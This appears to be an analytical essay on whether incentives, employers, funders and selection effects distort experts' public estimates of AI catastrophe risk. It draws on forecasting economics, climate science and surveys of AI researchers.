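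Say that audiences give 40% of their attention to predictions of disaster and 60% to reassurance, and that speakers with the same message share its attention equally. If n of the 100 speakers predict disaster, each of them gets 40%/n of all the attention, and each of the others gets 60%/(100 − n). The two are equal when n is 40. With fewer than 40 predicting disaster, someone would gain by joining them, and with more, someone would gain by leaving. More generally, if g is the share of attention that goes to disaster, then

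number predicting disaster = 100·g

The speakers' shared 10% credence no longer affects how many of them predict disaster. If all 100 speakers lowered their credence to 1%, or raised it to 50%, 40 of them would still predict disaster. In the original model, a reader could infer the shared credence by counting these predictions, but here the count reflects only the audience's demand for them.

Moderate opinions are underrepresented under these rules. Speakers might also have a third message to choose, "about 10%, but I'm unsure". If it attracts 5% of the attention, while alarm still attracts 40% and reassurance 55%, only five of the 100 speakers will choose it, even though all of them believe it.

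Real speakers presumably dislike saying things they don't believe. In the two-message version, if predicting disaster were as unpleasant for each speaker as losing half an average share of attention, about 30 would predict it instead of 40. A selection effect could also produce the 40–60 split without any dishonesty. If experts sincerely disagreed and editors chose whom to quote according to the same appetite, readers would see the same proportions.

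Forecasts of all kinds often bring immediate rewards. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes several uses of forecasts, few of which depend on accuracy. Some forecasts are small talk, like a guess at who will win the Champions League. Others are bids for attention, and he thinks the AI industry now gets so much attention that it distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasts can also build a reputation without being especially good. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had mixed results but heavily advertised his successes.

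A forecast can also be a way to influence someone. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to execute. The king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, and the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. The prediction saved his life, and would have done so whether or not it was true.

Harford accepts that traffic and weather forecasts help people make decisions, but he questions whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Even an accurate number can fail to help. He cites a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking hard about whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. His examples show that people make forecasts for many reasons, but they are not evidence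 about any particular AI expert's motives.

### How little a safe decade teaches

Economists mostly study point forecasts, such as a growth rate. If someone predicts 2% growth and the economy grows 5%, everyone can see the error. A p(doom) is a probability, and neither survival nor catastrophe contradicts a forecast of 10%. The usual remedy is to check many forecasts together. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she said 30%. But an expert on AI catastrophe has only one such event to forecast, and calibration is a weak test anyway. Marinovic and colleagues cite a proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it in the long run by randomizing her forecasts suitably.

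Still, a listener can learn something from each year that passes safely. Suppose she starts with equal trust in two forecasters, one who says that catastrophe has a 10% chance per decade and one who says 1%. Ten safe years go by. The first forecaster gave this a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the listener's trust in the first should fall from 50% to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

At this rate, her trust would take about 31 safe decades to fall to 5%. If the first forecaster had said 95%, one safe decade would have been enough.

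The table gives the result for several forecasts, each against a rival who says 1% per decade. For the forecasts to 2100, it assumes the same risk in every decade.

| Stated forecast | Chance it implies for the first ten years | Listener's trust after ten safe years (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 10% | 48% |
| 50% within ten years | 50% | 34% |
| 95% within ten years | 95% | 5% |
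| 50% by 2100 | 9% | 48% |
| 99% by 2100 | 46% | 35% |
| 99%, no date | Unstated | 50% |

A forecaster can protect her reputation by giving a moderate number or a distant deadline, or by giving any number with no deadline. If the first decade passes safely, a forecast of 50% by 2100 hurts her reputation no more than a forecast of 10% within ten years. Hubinger specified both an outcome and a period, which exposes him more than most, yet on these figures a safe decade would lower his reputation by only about two points. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is far more extreme, but a safe decade would not lower his reputation at all because he gave no deadline.

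Very low estimates are the safest, but only slightly. Marinovic and colleagues describe work by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot on a decision maker who gives each expert a weight and revises it once the outcome is known. Under their rule, which the table also uses, an expert's new weight is proportional to her old weight times the probability she gave to what happened. Here, Vera's credence in a catastrophe in the coming decade is 10%, and her rival says 1%. If someone will revise the weights whatever happens, Vera maximizes her expected weight by saying about 5.5%, which is closer to her rival's number. If only survivors revise the weights, nobody can reward her for having foreseen the catastrophe, so she does best to say 0%. After a safe decade, 0% leaves her with a weight of 50.3%, against 47.6% for the honest 10%, a gain so small that almost any other motive could outweigh it.

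A forecaster's good record on other questions can't settle whether their estimate of AI catastrophe is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is brilliant at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to predicting alien landings. They also calculate how many forecasts it would take to detect someone who overstates small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but one forecaster never states less than 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

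The logarithmic rule does penalize the opposite mistake without limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never make up the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should state the higher end of her range. This goes too far, because under that rule she does best by stating her average credence. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate, the average is about 5%. She can honestly state that figure, even though it is proportionally much closer to the top of her range than to the bottom.

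Dates make a failed forecast memorable. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares warnings about AI with *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Because Ehrlich named a decade, critics like Recht can still cite the failure. Forecasters who keep moving the deadline avoid this. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. He suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation feels much as it did in 2025. A listener would learn almost nothing about a forecast of 10% per decade from three safe years, since her trust in it would fall only to 49%. Those years would do much more damage to the credibility of anyone who had been nearly certain of disaster by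 then.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the expert's forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for one bank's growth forecast, but many people who warn about AI hope their warnings will reduce the danger.

Suppose Vera thinks the risk is 20% if she stays silent, and that governments will respond to every ten points in her public estimate with measures that cut the risk by five points. If she says 20%, the risk falls to 10%, so her estimate is too high. The only estimate that is still correct after she announces it is 13.3%, which lowers the risk by about 6.7 points. She might well prefer to say 20%, because it is her honest estimate of the risk if nobody reacts and because saying it reduces the risk more. But unless she explains that the 20% assumes no reaction, her listeners can't tell which risk she means.

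A forecast could also raise the risk. Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, calls writing down a forecast the first step towards making it happen. If talk of dangerously powerful AI mainly attracted investors and rival developers, and every ten points in Vera's estimate added five points to the risk, she would have to say 40% to be right.

Either effect further reduces the little we can learn from a decade without a catastrophe. The person who gave the warning can say it worked, her critics can say there was never any danger, and the outcome alone does not show who is right.

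### Numbers chosen for their effect

If the outcome is never observed, later scoring cannot restrain a bias towards an employer or a cause, and poor public information may make the bias larger. Marinovic and colleagues model a forecaster whom the market rewards for leaning one way. The size of her lean is proportional to t/(v + t), where t is the precision of her evidence and v is the precision of public knowledge. This factor is 0.5 when the two are equally precise and 0.8 when public knowledge is a quarter as precise as her evidence. The public knows very little about the risk of AI catastrophe, so the bias may be large there, but the result carries over only loosely because the outcome in their model is eventually observed.

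The advocacy motive can push estimates down as well as up. If governments acted on a risk they believed was above 5%, but dismissed anyone who said more than 50% as a crank, a campaigner who believed 2% would have a reason to say 10%. So would one who believed 90%. An opponent of regulation who believed 8% would have a reason to say 3%. The estimates of those who wanted action would cluster between the two thresholds.

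Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose using such estimates in policy, write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be enough to make AI a top priority for society. If that is right, a campaigner gains little by giving a higher figure. Hinton, Amodei and Musk have all given or accepted figures between 10% and 25%, which is roughly what we would expect if they chose their figures as campaigners. But their figures would also cluster if they were herding, or if all three sincerely thought the risk was serious and rounded their guesses.

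### Whether audiences allow for known motives

These incentives may not matter much, because listeners know who is speaking. Readers of Hubinger's post could see that he worked for Anthropic, and in response Shendruk told her readers not to trust the number. If all listeners adjusted accurately for the speaker's incentives, they would not be misled on average, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

However, a listener has to know roughly how large the bias is to discount a number accurately. Investors can estimate stock analysts' average error by comparing years of forecasts with results, and then subtract it from new forecasts. Nobody has results to compare with a p(doom), so one listener may subtract two percentage points and another fifteen, with no record of outcomes to bring their corrections closer together.

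Many listeners may not discount experts' estimates at all. Dean Valentine, another LessWrong author, thinks most people assume that an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure, because the probabilities they usually meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, do. In his post *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026), he imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests that researchers say outright that no good models exist and that the number is what they would give if forced, though he concedes that people who quote the number usually leave out such caveats. Gold makes a similar point about job titles, and Narayanan and Kapoor about people's readiness to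 trust a claim about risk more once it has a number. All of them rely on their impressions of audiences, and none reports an experiment.

If the models are right, some listeners believe too much and others too little, which gives a speaker a further reason to inflate. Suppose Vera's credence is 10% and she says 20%. Half her audience takes the number literally, and the other half dismisses it as salesmanship and settles on 0%. The average belief is then 10%, the same as her credence, although no listener holds it. If she had said 10%, the average would have been 5%.

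## What the records of paid forecasters show

Economists can test these models on the thousands of dated forecasts that stock analysts and economic forecasters have published. Researchers can't observe what the forecasters believed at the time, so they look for patterns that honest forecasts shouldn't have, such as predictable errors or forecasts that depend on who employs the forecaster. Most of these patterns also have innocent explanations, so few of the studies are conclusive on their own.

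### Young analysts and established names

Brokerages can see within months how far off their analysts' earnings forecasts were. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At the same level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs for straying from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often, as one would expect if they knew these risks and waited to see what others forecast.

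These job losses are really exits from the profession. Hong and Kubik (2003) point out in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts are hard to track after they leave, so some may have gone on to something better. In a master's dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) found a similar penalty for boldness in data from 1983 to 2013. The penalty was smaller after 2003, when US regulators and the largest investment firms agreed on new rules about conflicts of interest.

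If young analysts suppress bold forecasts, investors probably lose information. Clement and Tse, cited by Marinovic and colleagues, found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those near the consensus.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that older and more established economic forecasters made more radical predictions, which were generally less accurate. He used the forecasts that *Business Week* printed at the end of each year, a sample that covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). Each extra decade of experience took a forecaster about 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus forecast for economic growth, which is often only 2% or 3%.

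Age itself was probably not the cause, because forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded consulting firms named after themselves became much bolder. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told the magazine.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and his results contradicted Lamont's. That survey doesn't publish respondents' names, so a bold forecast brings them no publicity, which might explain the difference. But Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, report that respondents, for convenience, send it the same numbers they give to surveys that do name them. If so, anonymity can't explain the difference, and Lamont's result may depend heavily on the 11 founders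 in his sample.

### Publicity and the type of employer

Laster and colleagues tested their publicity model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms sent to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They reasoned that a manufacturer wants accuracy because it uses forecasts for planning, whereas an independent consultant needs publicity. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, more than double the 0.37 points for industrial corporations. Banks were also fairly close to the consensus, and securities firms were further from it.

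Employer type explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. So if publicity caused these differences between employers, it spread the forecasts out without moving the average up or down.

Departing from the consensus made these forecasters less accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both, which suggests that most of the winners were lucky. Independent forecasters had the largest errors.

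Laster and colleagues did not observe forecasters' pay. They inferred whether an employer valued publicity from its type of business. Selection could also explain the gap, since people with unusual opinions may prefer to work for themselves.

They also describe a rival idea, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis after the card index where journalists kept phone numbers. A forecaster might gain by being the pessimist or optimist whom reporters can rely on for an extreme view, even if she is never right. She would be on the same side of the consensus every year, whereas the publicity model makes no prediction about how one person's forecasts compare from year to year.

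### Rewards for optimism

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, meaning it organizes the offering and finds buyers. Analysts at the same bank often later publish forecasts about the company. Hong and Kubik cite several studies, including Lin and McNichols (1998) and Michaely and Womack (1999), which found that these analysts tend to be more positive about the company than analysts elsewhere.

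A conflict of interest could explain that, but a company might also choose a bank whose analysts already liked it. Michaely and Womack asked about 30 investment professionals whether the optimism came from conflicts of interest, errors of judgement or this kind of selection, and most blamed conflicts of interest. The respondents knew the business well, but they were few and were giving opinions about other people's motives.

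Hong and Kubik tested whether accurate analysts were rewarded with better jobs, using the records of 12,336 analysts who worked for 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They treated a move into one of the ten or so most prestigious brokerages as a step up and a move out of one as a step down. The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely than other analysts to move up, and the least accurate were 62% more likely to move down.

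Hong and Kubik also found that, after controlling for accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely than others to move up to a higher-status brokerage and 38% less likely to move down. The 90% amounts to only about two and a half percentage points, because fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at lower-status brokerages moved up in a typical year. Brokerages seem to have rewarded optimism without penalizing pessimism, since the most pessimistic analysts had no detectable disadvantage.

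If the motive was to win banking business, optimism should matter most for companies that the analyst's own brokerage had taken public. Hong and Kubik found weak evidence of this. For analysts who covered such companies, inaccuracy was less likely to lead to a step down, and optimism gave more protection against one, but both differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level. They also argue that optimism mattered more during the late-1990s stock boom, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

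A bank can get optimistic forecasts through hiring, without any analyst misreporting his beliefs. In an example from the financial press, Merrill Lynch's technology analyst Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and could not accept the numbers that company managers gave him. After he left, the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow managers' projections. If Blodget believed those projections, both analysts were giving their sincere views.

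Mergers between brokerages offer better evidence about cause and effect, because they change how many analysts cover a company for reasons that usually have little to do with it. Marinovic and colleagues report that Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) used such mergers and found less bias where more analysts competed. Marinovic and colleagues also cite Fang and Yasuda (2009), who found that an analyst's personal reputation restrains conflicts of interest.

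Employers' interests can affect economic forecasts too. According to Laster and colleagues, Ito (1990) found that forecasters of the dollar-yen exchange rate leaned towards the rate that would benefit their employer, such as an importer or exporter. Ito called these forecasts "wishful expectations" and could not determine whether the forecasters were misreporting their beliefs or believed what suited their employers. Laster and colleagues found no such lean in the *Blue Chip* growth forecasts, but they note that their employer categories don't distinguish firms by how much they gain from growth.

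### Exaggeration or honest error

The career models predict that forecasts will bunch too tightly around the consensus, and the contest models predict that they will spread too widely. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), whose work Marinovic and colleagues review, found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Their test looks at how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high. This should happen about half the time if analysts publish their honest estimates, less often if they shade them towards the consensus, and more often if they exaggerate.

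Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight, especially when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. This combines exaggeration with the optimism that brokerages reward. Evidence from buy and sell recommendations instead suggests herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if investors know that analysts usually herd and break away only when they have strong evidence.

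Economic forecasters seem to exaggerate as well. Marinovic and colleagues applied their model to 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts of US growth from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters put a weight of about 27% on their private information, whereas an honest forecast would have given it about 13%. The estimated weight on reputation (δ in the model) was about half a percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On these figures, the forecasters behaved almost as if only the contest mattered, though Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

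Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) preferred a psychological explanation of this kind. Laster and colleagues describe their results for forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. For every 0.1 percentage points that a forecaster moved above the previous month's consensus, her error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so more than half of a typical departure from the consensus was a mistake. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, likewise argue that forecasters sincerely react too strongly to their own news.

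Gemmi and Valchev tried to separate strategy from sincere overreaction. A forecaster who simply overreacts should do so to all news, while one who wants to stand out should give too much weight to what only she knows and too little to public information. Gemmi and Valchev found the second pattern in the Philadelphia survey, in which about 40 forecasters take part each quarter. The forecasters gave too little weight to public information, and they neglected the survey's own previous average even more than newly published economic data. A forecaster who wants to differ from her rivals would neglect that average because it shows what they are forecasting.

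Gemmi and Valchev then applied the test to forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for internal use and release only five years later, and found neither distortion. This is some of the best evidence that an audience changes what forecasters report, although the central bank's staff may also differ from private forecasters in method and resources. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that private forecasters' beliefs differed from one another by 20% to 80% less than their published numbers did. They also estimate that the strategic distortion made the average forecast 30% to 100% more precise, because the forecasters revealed more of their private information and their individual errors cancelled out.

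Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that common tests can indicate herding or exaggeration even when forecasters ignore one another. If each forecast includes a random individual error, perhaps from an odd model, the highest forecasts will tend to be too high and the lowest too low, just as if everyone were exaggerating. Tests can also mislead if some forecasters update their information only occasionally. Clements allowed for this when he studied US inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013, and he found little evidence of either herding or exaggeration. Gemmi and Valchev's comparison of public with private information addresses part of his criticism, but the two papers' conclusions still differ on how strategic the survey forecasts are.

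### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Climate science may be a closer parallel to AI, because its experts warn the public about a danger that develops over decades. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientific assessments had underestimated some key effects of warming and less often overestimated others. They also examined how scientists handled particular questions, such as Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They explained the pattern by arguing that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and so hold dramatic claims to a higher standard of proof than reassuring ones.

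This evidence is weaker than a large sample of scored forecasts. Someone else might choose different cases, and a projection can be too low because the science was incomplete rather than because the scientists were cautious. In its 2007 report, for instance, the UN climate panel left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its main sea-level projections because nobody could yet model them well, and it told readers so. The panel also erred towards overstatement in the same report, wrongly suggesting that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it later withdrew. Still, Brysse and her colleagues describe a pressure towards understatement that doesn't depend on who funds the scientists or on any dishonesty.

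### Whether AI experts face the same conditions

Hong and colleagues found that analysts faced a penalty for bold forecasts separate from any penalty for inaccurate ones. No manager can mark down a young AI researcher for an inaccurate p(doom), but a manager who knows what other people say can still distrust a junior who departs from it. Many young researchers in companies and universities have such a manager. Whether this pressure pushed estimates up or down would depend on what their colleagues already say. Analysts have to publish forecasts, but few AI researchers have to state a p(doom), so career pressure may silence them more often than it changes their numbers. The public record would then show a selection effect.

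Lamont's founders have closer counterparts among people who speak about AI risk. Some run their own institutes or make their living from books and lectures, so they depend on their own reputations much as his consultants did. If they respond in the same way, their estimates should be further from the middle, in both directions, than those of salaried researchers. No accuracy ranking will reward them, but reporters may still call them as known pessimists or optimists. Anyone who relies on those calls also has a reason not to change their estimate.

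Averaging may not cancel exaggeration in estimates of AI catastrophe as well as it did in growth forecasts, where forecasters had about as much room below the consensus as above it. If ten AI experts all believe the probability is 5%, but three say 1% and three say 30% to stand out, the median is still 5% but the average is 11.3%. The average is more than double what they believe because no one can go more than five points below 5%.

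The stock analysts' employers mostly wanted optimism, whereas an AI company may gain from either alarm or calm. Promotion for accuracy, competition from other analysts and concern for personal reputation all limited the analysts' bias. These restraints depended on companies eventually announcing their earnings, so they would be weaker for AI experts. But AI researchers may also face less pressure from their employers, because few AI companies employ them to state a p(doom), while a brokerage sells its analysts' forecasts. Chief executives are the most likely exception, since speaking to investors and governments is part of their job.

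Marinovic and colleagues mention another reason for analysts' optimism: analysts need access to information from the companies they cover. This motive can operate even if forecasts are never checked against an outcome, and outside researchers who depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models may have it too.

If the exaggeration in economic surveys comes from a contest, there is less reason to expect it in estimates of AI catastrophe, because a contest needs an outcome to decide the winner. But if Bordalo and colleagues are right that people sincerely overreact to their own news, exaggeration doesn't require a contest, and an AI researcher who has just watched a new model do something alarming might overreact in the same way.

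The norms that Brysse and her colleagues describe probably also affect many AI scientists, particularly in universities. But climate scientists write their best-known assessments in large groups, and governments approve the summaries line by line, so cautious participants have many chances to soften a claim. An AI expert can give a p(doom) in an interview without anyone else's agreement.

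## Surveys of AI experts by employer, funder and anonymity

If employers influence AI experts as they seem to influence stock analysts, people at AI companies should give different estimates of the risk from people elsewhere. The best check is to ask both groups the same question, so that wording can't explain any difference in their answers. Researchers who have done this found little difference between company staff and academics. People who work on AI safety do give much higher estimates, though that gap could exist even if everyone reports their true beliefs.

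### Company staff and academics

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. In November 2025 the institute reported the first three rounds of forecasts, on subjects such as AI's use at work and its electricity consumption. It compared every pair of expert groups on each question whose answer could indicate faster or slower AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while about 20 would be expected by chance. Company staff did not consistently expect more from AI than academics or policy researchers did.

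Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the institute could have missed a moderate difference between their answers and everyone else's. These rounds also covered AI progress, and the panel did not address disaster until 2026.

The institute did find a gap between its panel and the heads of AI companies. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August 2025, when a user on X wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that this was about right. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends implied.

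A chief executive can attract investors and recruits by promising a great deal, whereas an engineer gains nothing by saying the same in a survey. That would explain why leaders stand out from their staff. But people who expect rapid change are also more likely to found AI companies, and executives see models that the public doesn't. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the most quotable remarks of a few famous people against the median answer of a few hundred, and a median doesn't show individual respondents' bold views.

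*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them, so two employees of AI companies will often disagree with each other more than the typical employee disagrees with the typical economist. AI companies therefore don't seem to impose a common view on their staff about economic questions. They might have more influence on answers about catastrophe, because an employee's worries about that would embarrass them more.

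Surveys that ask more directly about catastrophe have produced a similar result. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey's methods, adds that the medians for industry and for academia were both at least 5%. Both groups are therefore worried, though their medians could still differ above that level.

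Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts has since published a successor with answers from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle summarises the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People whose careers depend on AI progress are unlikely to give that answer out of self-interest.

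A team at University College London instead asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, compared with 5% for hype and 11% for malicious use, the most common answer. The share who named existential risk was about the same in industry and academia, so here too the employer seems to have made little difference.

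The 3%, which Karanam takes as a corrective to headlines about extinction, doesn't contradict the 5% median from AI Impacts. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain could reasonably name misinformation instead. The count also depends on the sorting of answers, which Karanam did mostly by hand. Adding the separate categories for "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" would bring the total to at most about 8%. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, points out that the London team had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

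In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, industry staff were more inclined than academics to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, as one would expect if companies made their staff complacent. Industry staff averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). But industry staff were less inclined to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), the opposite of what loyalty to an employer would suggest. Fewer than 20 industry staff answered, so both differences could easily be chance.

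Academics are an imperfect control group in these comparisons. Many AI professors have worked for the large companies or take research money from them, and many of their students hope for jobs there. If company money had made both academics and company employees less worried, their answers would still match.

### Why safety researchers give higher numbers

Safety researchers answered very differently from other respondents in Field's data. They averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. On whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, they averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of them had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's project, so they may not represent safety researchers in general.

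The people who lead the field give high probabilities as well. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

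Some of that difference comes from the question, which did not specify AI as the cause. One attendee wrote that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a social collapse. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Most of the rest could be a selection effect. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom half believe the risk is 2% and half believe it is 20%, so that their mean is 11%. People who think the risk is high are more likely to want to work on it, so say that 1% of the first half and 9% of the second join safety groups. That makes five recruits who believe 2% and 45 who believe 20%, and the mean in the safety groups is

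(5 × 2% + 45 × 20%) / 50 ≈ 18%

Everyone is sincere, yet the safety groups' mean is about seven points above the whole profession's. The 950 people outside those groups have a mean of 10.6%, so a survey of them alone would hardly show that anyone had left.

The same joining rates can produce a gap as wide as the real one. If a third of researchers believed the risk was 45% and the rest believed it was 2%, the mean for all of them would be about 16%, as AI Impacts found in 2023. The mean in safety groups would be 37%, slightly above the figure from the summit. The gap alone is therefore no evidence of distortion, but nobody has measured the real joining rates, so selection may not explain all of it.

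An audience can select itself in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean for AI researchers in 2023. Few of them can have had a professional reason to inflate the risk. The difference more likely reflects who chose to attend, although changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress probably contributed too.

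To separate selection from motivated belief, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined a safety group or a company. If selection is the explanation, recruits to safety groups were already worried when they applied. If their estimates rose afterwards, the cause might be bias from the job, but it might also be what they had read about the subject in those years, so even this test would not be conclusive.

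### Who pays for the surveys and for safety work

AI Impacts has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and from Effective Altruism Funds. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that these ties and the wording of the questions made some researchers suspect that AI Impacts' 2023 survey was skewed towards alarming results.

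Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would wipe people out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

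Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. In its FAQ, AI Impacts responds to the charge that it set out to please its funders. It argues that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to slant the results to get more. It also spent about $100,000 on $50 payments to respondents to raise the response rate, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased sample.

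The argument from easy funding is weak, since funders may have been easy to persuade because they liked the earlier results. AI Impacts has better evidence about who answered. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 it tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, including some that campaign on AI risk, and the response rate hardly changed.

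The most persuasive check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. But about 17,000 of the roughly 20,000 people invited did not take part. At most 45% of respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment below 5%. If 51% of the non-respondents would have put it below 5%, the median for all 20,000 would be below 5%. Refusals like Dietterich's could plausibly cause a shift of that size, but they could hardly bring the median close to zero.

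A survey's funder can influence the questions without influencing the answers. A researcher who has never thought about extinction will give a probability if asked for one, and journalists can then report that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. When the London team asked an open question, almost no answers mentioned extinction. Neither design is neutral, and the choice between them depends partly on what the people running the survey consider important.

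Open Philanthropy also paid for the study by Karger and colleagues. The main result would have disappointed a funder hoping for dramatic forecasts, since most respondents expected economic growth only slightly faster than official forecasters do. The experts forecast annual growth of only around 4% even when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

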